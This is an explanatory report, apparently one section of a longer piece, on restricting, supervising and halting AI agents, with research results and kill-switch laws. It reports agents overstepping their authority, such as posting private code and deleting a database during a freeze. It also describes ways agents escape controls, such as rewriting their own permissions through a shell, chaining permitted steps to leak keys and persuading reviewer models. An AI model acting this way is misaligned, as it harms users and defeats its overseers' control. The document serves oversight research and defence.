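*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for running agents that assigns each tool a tier based on the kinds of access its code uses. Each kind of access, such as writing files or contacting a website, has a fixed rating for how far its effects can be undone. A tool takes the worst rating among them, so one irreversible effect puts it in the lowest tier.

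| Tier | The tool's least reversible effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jail | it changes nothing | reading a file |
| Tame | L3M can restore what was there before | editing a file in the workspace |
| Feral | L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the change | saving a new version of code to the agent's own branch |
| Wild | L3M can't restore the earlier state | running a shell command |

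The agent can use tame tools without asking, and an exception makes many tools tame. If a person has limited every kind of access a tool uses to particular places, the tool counts as tame even if nobody can undo its effects. Examples include saving code to the agent's own branch, publishing code to an approved repository, and requesting pages from an approved website.

This exception makes sense for deciding where people should spend their attention, but it doesn't suit a requirement of no lasting effects. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding an agent can't recall published code or a web request. An operator who wants to meet the strongest reading of the requirement would have to ignore the exception and remove those tools too.

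### Permissions that end with the subtask

An agent may need a powerful tool for only a few minutes of a long task. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO to withdraw permission to use such a tool when the agent no longer needs it.

In the main example, a coding agent must pass a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks the request against rules fixed before the task began, then issues a handle that works only for that file and that kind of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options available to the model. The model can't extend the permission by reporting that it is still working, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as a test result it has obtained itself.

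Santos-Grueiro tested six cases in which a script obtained permission to write, used it once, and tried to use it again after the subtask had ended. PORTICO rejected the second attempt in all six cases, while a comparison system that issued the same permissions but never withdrew them accepted it every time.

Santos-Grueiro describes this as a check that the protocol works as designed. It used six scripted cases, so it can't show how often a real agent would misuse an old permission. A follow-up with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gave the same result in six cases covering file changes, code history and network requests, but the model had explicit instructions to reuse the permission.

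Taking tools away helps with a halt because fewer permissions are open at any given moment. If the firm's agent had finished with the package registry at 14:07, it would have lost the ability to publish by 14:10. The contractor's payment would still have gone through, because the agent requested it while the payment permission was still needed. PORTICO can stop a call already in progress only if the system checks the handle again immediately before the write takes effect. It also cannot control shell commands or network connections that bypass its tools.

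### Approving one call at a time

A firm can keep the payment tool and have someone approve each use. Metere divides the life of an irreversible call into four states:

1. **Request.** The agent proposes the call and gives its reasons, and the runtime records both.
2. **Decide.** A broker approves or denies the call. The broker may be a person, a fixed policy or a remote service.
3. **Execute.** If the broker approves, the runtime makes the call and records whether it succeeded.
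4. **Audit.** A shared identifier links the records, so that anyone can later trace the call from request to result.

If the broker is a person who doesn't reply in time, the runtime denies the request. A request still waiting at the halt therefore expires without effect, but only if the pause holds the call, and in several frameworks it didn't. A broker that denies every request amounts to removing every irreversible tool, and Metere suggests making such a broker the default if the operator hasn't chosen one.

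#### How good are people's decisions?

Metere claims that busy operators approve everything without thinking, but gives no measurements. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, offers some evidence on how well people decide. In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

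| How people gave permission | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, though nobody had requested the deletion. Seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome an offer of travel insurance they hadn't asked for. Even so, requiring approval didn't keep the assistant within its task.

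The people who set rules could remove a capability by choosing "never", but they did so for only 16 of 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

The study doesn't show what happens when people have many requests to approve. People in the first group spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each, and nothing real was at stake. It does show that approval can fail even when there is little to approve. People who got fewer requests didn't make better decisions, although the groups differed in other ways and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules.

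Approving every call also fits less and less well with how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer.

#### Having another model review the call

L3M reduces the number of human decisions by sending risky calls to a second model first. If the second model objects to a call, the agent can withdraw it, switch to a safer tool or defend its choice. A person decides only if the two models still disagree.

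In tests that reviewed only shell commands, such disagreements arose in 2.4% of the reviewed calls. Another 6% of calls were switched to a tame tool. Each review typically took 8.6 seconds, and the agent and reviewer together used about 85% more model calls than an unreviewed agent.

It isn't clear how much protection this provides. The reviewer initially objected to about a third of the calls, but accepted the agent's defence in about nine in ten second rounds. It may have been too cautious at first or too easily persuaded later. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation can leave out where a value came from or what private data a request contains, and they don't treat the review as a security boundary.

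### How much useful work is lost?

Eisenach and colleagues measured what agents lose when their tools are restricted, using 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. All agents used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, without review | 41.7% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |

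The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the same program ran both agents. With the tame tools, the agent could do about two-thirds of what it could do with a shell. The tame tools compare less favourably when individual successful attempts are counted, with 18 against 34 for the shell. Some of the gap between L3M and Claude Code is unrelated to safety, because nobody had yet tuned L3M for performance.

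These figures don't apply directly to an office. An agent does worse on command-line tasks when it loses its command line. The tame tier can also include irreversible tools with limited reach, so a firm that removed those as well might lose more.

Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that how tools are taken away matters a great deal. On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed access beyond the starting files, agents succeeded in 21% of runs when their access stayed fixed and narrow. Temporary permissions raised this to 87%, compared with 97% for agents with broad access from the start. On real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent either had no approved way to renew them or failed to ask.

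None of these tests covers a task that consists mainly of the irreversible step. An agent without a payment tool can't pay an invoice, but a tool that only drafts payments may preserve most of the agent's value. If the agent spends ten minutes matching the invoice to the contract and the owner needs ten seconds to submit the payment, the agent has done nearly all the work.

The balance is different for an agent that answers 200 customers a day. If someone needs 30 seconds to read each draft, the firm needs 100 minutes of staff time every day. Yan's participants took eight seconds per decision, which would reduce the total to about 27 minutes, but they let through 40% of the unrequested actions.

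Removing a tool can also take away far more than the operator wants. Figma, a design software company, had a tool that repeatedly copied Apple's Weather app when users gave it general requests. The company disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower way to prevent the copying, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents.

### How a removed capability can come back

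#### Through a general tool

Removing the email tool achieves little if the agent still has a shell with internet access and the firm's mail password, because it can write a short program that sends the email. The operator therefore has to remove both tools and credentials, including stray credentials like the token that PocketOS's agent found.

A shell may let an agent restore its own permissions. In L3M, an agent with an unrestricted shell could change the records that define what it may do, and only the review of that command could stop it. This is one reason to judge a shell by the most dangerous thing an agent could do with it, even if the agent normally uses it to search files.

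L3M offers a safer way to give agents some of a shell's flexibility. An agent can write new tools in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and a tool can use only permissions the agent already has. In the tests, agents with these tools solved only one more task out of 37. L3M also has no proof that a malicious program couldn't affect the computer while the program is being loaded.

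#### Through a series of permitted steps

Several reversible writes can lead to an irreversible result. Suppose an agent can change a customer's delivery address and mark an order as ready. The firm can undo either change in its database. But if the agent makes both, the warehouse may send the parcel to a stranger before anyone notices.

The same can happen with information. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that can read a secret key and publish code to an approved repository. The agent can copy the key into a file and publish the file there, and it has permission for every step.

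Some tools assess a series of actions as a whole. POLAR, which looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it, can also add up the losses from reversing a series of calls, as Kang and colleagues explain in an appendix. That could reveal ten small cancellation fees that add up to a large one, but not the misdirected parcel, unless someone had given it information about how the warehouse uses the database.

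Another defence is to divide the permissions between two agents. In one of L3M's examples, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no internet access. It sends questions to a second agent, which can search the web but can't see the code. If every exchange of questions is padded to k bytes in total, the information about the source code that can leave is at most

8k bits,

however many web requests the second agent makes. This holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate, including through the timing of their messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce the limit. It also protects large files better than short secrets. A limit of 100 bytes allows 800 bits, enough to reveal three 256-bit keys.

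### Can the agent keep the tool and avoid misusing it?

The alternative to removing the tools is to train the agent to avoid irreversible changes. Researchers studied this before language-model agents existed. Waghmare and Sufi mention two early approaches in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. One teaches the agent to return to its starting state, so that it can avoid situations it can't reliably leave. The other, called relative reachability, penalises the agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached.

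A simple form of the penalty is

β × (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0),

where the sum covers N possible states s. R₀(s) is 1 if state s would still be reachable had the agent done nothing, and R(s) is 1 if it is reachable now; otherwise each is 0. The number β sets how much the penalty matters.

Suppose only two things can change in the firm's world: whether the release notes have the agent's edit, and whether the customer knows the price. That gives four states. Editing the notes leaves all four reachable, so the penalty is zero. Sending the email cuts off the two states in which the customer doesn't know the price, so the penalty is β × 2/4 = β/2.

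If sending an email earns the agent a reward of 1, the agent will send it when β is below 2 and hold back when β is above 2. The penalty therefore discourages irreversible acts but doesn't forbid them. A high enough penalty also stops the agent from sending emails the owner wants. Nobody can list all the states of a firm's customers and suppliers, so the calculation works only with a simplified model of the world.

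#### What current agents do

Developers now rely mostly on training and written instructions. *Parallax* argues that these improve a model's judgement but don't constrain its actions. Replit's agent, for example, deleted Lemkin's database during an explicit freeze on changes.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority when nothing prevents it. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, developed 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

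Each task could be completed safely, but the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The researchers ran four recent models in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside its authority. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall: agents took the forbidden action in 19.3% of cases at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, they took it 17.9% of the time when it would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyday pressures led agents to take the forbidden action more often than malicious instructions did, at 23.5% compared with 17.6%.

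The 19.2% includes harmless actions, such as adding an unrequested reaction to the user's own code proposal, so it isn't a rate of irreversible writes. The tasks were also built around situations that had already caused trouble, so an agent doing routine work would probably exceed its authority less often. The study is still good evidence that agents with access to a tool sometimes use it without permission.

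*SNARE* (2026), which searches for situations that lead coding agents to overstep, found a similar rate of 19.51% on harmless requests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of tasks that stated exactly what it was allowed to do. When they removed that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. A firm should therefore state the limits, but it can't expect to think of every one.

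#### Asking before acting

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should hold back when they lack the information to act, because an early irreversible action limits every later correction. Programs that make agents ask before continuing seem to help. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents took unrequested actions substantially more often in more permissive programs than in OpenHands, which makes them ask.

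In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject. Asking may not have caused it, since some tasks may make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to exceed its authority. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, which real people might not do, as Yan's participants showed.

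Agents that ask more often will interrupt people more, but users seem to complain less about interruptions than about agents that don't ask. Of the user reports analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 276 described an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, while 81 described an agent asking when it should have carried on. People may be more likely to report a deleted file than a needless question, so the true difference could be smaller.

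## What do laws require of a stop, and when is stopping itself harmful?

An owner can do damage by stopping an agent at the wrong moment. Some jobs consist of several writes that only make sense together, and a halt between them leaves the firm's records only partly updated. Engineers try instead to bring a machine to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. European law will require the same of some AI systems, but it doesn't explain what a safe state is for an agent.

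### A transfer stopped halfway

Suppose a customer of the firm has paid €500 in advance, and the agent is moving her balance from an old billing system to a new one. At 15:00:00 the agent takes €500 off her old balance (the debit). At 15:00:02 it is due to add €500 to her new balance (the credit). The owner presses stop at 15:00:01.

| What happens at the halt | Old balance | New balance | Customer's total | Write after the halt |
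|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at once | €0 | €0 | €0 | none |
| The credit goes ahead, then the agent stops | €0 | €500 | €500 | the agent's credit |
| The agent stops, and another program reverses the debit | €500 | €0 | €500 | the other program's repair |

Unlike the other two, the immediate stop makes no further write and loses the customer's money. If her subscription renews at midnight, the new system will find no balance and charge her card.

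Letting the credit go ahead breaks the "no later writes" requirement. Reversing the debit doesn't break it if a separate program does the work under its own permission. Reversal also leaves both balances as they would have been without the agent, which suits an owner who no longer trusts what the agent was doing. Letting the credit go ahead is better when the debit can't be reversed, for example because the old system has stopped accepting deposits.

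Before reversing the debit, the repair program has to look up or block the credit request, as with any write whose reply may have been lost. Otherwise the customer could end up with €500 in each system.

The firm could also avoid the problem by making the debit and the credit a single transaction in one database, so that both happen or neither does. This often isn't possible across two separate systems, but the firm can still choose the order of the steps. If the agent made the credit first, a halt before the debit would leave the customer with €1,000 for a while instead of nothing. The firm might prefer that mistake with a regular customer, but not with a stranger who could spend the money and disappear.

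### How plants, trains and aircraft stop

Chemical plants are the best-established example of a planned shutdown. A reactor may hold hot material under pressure, and Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in an order that engineers worked out in advance. If a reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are backups in case that system fails. Engineers commonly design the equipment so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

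Machinery standards distinguish two kinds of stop that fit agents well. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, which would be like shutting down the server in the middle of the €500 transfer. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, which would be like reversing the debit and then revoking the agent's access.

The shutdown system must also be inaccessible to whatever it has to stop. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton, built to reprogram safety controllers, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Similarly, an agent that can edit the repair program, or the list of steps that program reverses, could use the repair to make further writes.

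A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An agent can play a role similar to that locomotive's if another program relies on it. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops.

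Some stops let work continue to a better stopping point. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern British train between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform. The US aviation regulator's March 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took effect immediately, but it also let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing.

A delayed stop can frighten people if nobody tells them it is under way. On the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train at Holland Park pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An agent's stop button should therefore show at once that the software has received the order, even if it can't yet truthfully report "stopped". Otherwise, the owner may cut the power halfway through the repair.

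### The case against a grace period

One objection to a grace period is that it gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. An agent that makes 20 writes a second could make 200 in a ten-second grace period. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds. If the owner pressed stop because an attacker controls the agent, letting it finish the current step may allow the attacker to complete a theft.

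Munirathinam's specification is open to this objection because it lets the agent finish the minimal step that leaves things safe. The agent then has to judge which step that is, and doubts about its judgement may be the reason for the halt.

A better design uses the extra time to resolve the unfinished step without letting the agent continue. The gate refuses every new request from the moment of the halt. A separate program then reverses or completes only steps the firm listed beforehand, and calls a person if it can't finish by a deadline. It should reverse a step wherever possible, because an agent that knew the firm would complete certain steps could start a harmful one just before a halt.

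This doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If a step can't be reversed and may be malicious, someone has to choose between leaving it half-done and finishing it. The firm could decide in advance that it would rather lose track of €500 for an hour than complete a suspicious transfer of €50,000.

Earlier warnings would make an orderly stop easier. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Such a warning would help with an agent that gradually drifts beyond its task, but not with one that does all its damage in a single call.

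### What four rules ask for

#### The EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or another procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The company that provides the system must build in this ability. Under another article, a company that uses the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

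The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to systems the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants. The second applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts. An agent that emails prices and pays contractors would probably fall outside both groups.

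The closest of the four readings to Article 14 is "no new actions", with the safe state as an extra condition. A regulator could argue that an agent isn't in a safe state if it has left behind a job that will harm someone at 02:00, which would bring the duty closer to "no pending effects". But the Act doesn't define a safe state, so either interpretation is possible.

#### NIST's MANAGE 2.4

The voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system (item MANAGE 2.4). An organisation could satisfy MANAGE 2.4 by switching the agent off, so it too calls only for "no new actions".

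#### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lists emergency shutdown among the protective measures that the science minister may recommend to companies. The head of any central government agency can also ask a company to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

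This again amounts to "no new actions", and only when life or health is at risk, so the firm's €900 payment wouldn't qualify. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no body is dedicated to it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into the shutdown function but adds no power to stop a running system.

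#### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's draft of 13 July would require large AI companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
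- shut the system down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these measures. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

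Stopping inference may not achieve even "no new actions", since the firm's program can carry on with work the model has already planned. Shutting the system down would meet that reading if the shutdown included the program. Often it wouldn't, because the bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so it would apply to the model's provider but not to the small firm. None of the four measures deals with scheduled jobs or payments already on their way.

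The draft recognises that stopping a system can be harmful. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. But the Secretary would only have to consider these points, and Perez notes that the bill doesn't say in what order to apply its measures.

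The AI kill switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran might not have covered the attack that prompted it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

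Other American proposals are less developed or aim at something else. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill-switch bill in mid-September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development when a catastrophic risk is imminent. It also describes a planned bill that would have NIST work out how organisations can find and control the agents they run. That could help with halts, since a firm can't stop an agent it doesn't know about.

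| Rule | Legal force | Nearest reading | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | binding, but not yet applicable | no new actions, ending in a safe state | what counts as a safe state |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | voluntary | no new actions | work already handed to other systems |
| Korea, Article 60 | binding once an agency makes a request, unless there is good cause to refuse | no new actions | harm to anything except life and health |
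| AI Kill Switch Act | a bill in committee | no new actions, if the shutdown includes the agent's program | scheduled jobs and payments in progress |

### How common are duties to stop?

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Of those seven, only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence provide a way to stop a system in operation. The Vietnamese law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also order a suspension.

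Some of the other binding duties have little to do with dangerous behaviour. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

The figure of seven in forty depends on which laws are included and how they are counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting those thirteen as one entry would make the figure seven in twenty-eight. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, and says the list is probably not exhaustive.

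The policies of leading AI companies don't fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but Perez found no commitment to being able to halt a model that is already running. Microsoft's standard comes closer. It calls for developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every user. But a rollback restores an earlier version of the software and wouldn't undo changes the system had made to a customer's records.

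### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents using rules Perez had fixed beforehand, and he resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

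In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 were stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

The 80% doesn't mean that people tried to stop these systems and failed. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. The database also misses many successful stops because they rarely make the news.

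Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, no one could have, usually because they lacked the legal authority (506 cases) and less often because they lacked the technology (126). For systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 of 35 cases.

The evidence is too weak for that reversal to matter for agents. Only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. The legal total also depends on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, even though the same rules accept that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance.

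The classifications are uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The finding that most reported incidents ended without a stop is fairly secure, because it also held when he used only the incidents on which both models had agreed, but the reasons they ended that way are less certain.

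### Several places to stop, and a plan for failure

Perez proposes two layers of reform. The first would make it more likely that someone can stop a dangerous system. Companies would have to remain able to stop an agent at each of the sites described earlier, from the model to the power supply. Public authorities would gain emergency powers over the infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system.

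Having several places to intervene helps when one of them fails, but using them in the wrong order could do harm. If the firm first cut off all access to its billing systems, the repair program couldn't return the customer's €500. Perez acknowledges that coordination is difficult. A single authority would need a way to reach every site, an order in which to act on them and a way to check that each stop had worked. Dividing the powers among several agencies would make coordination harder.

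The second layer prepares for a stop that comes too late, reaches only part of the system or meets resistance. It includes backup channels for stopping the system, measures to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that work without AI. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, so people need another source of water in the meantime.

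The firm's fallback could be as simple as a daily list of customers, balances and renewal dates that staff can use without the agent or its database. The car-rental companies that lost their bookings in April 2026 would have had much less to reconstruct if they had printed the next day's reservations.
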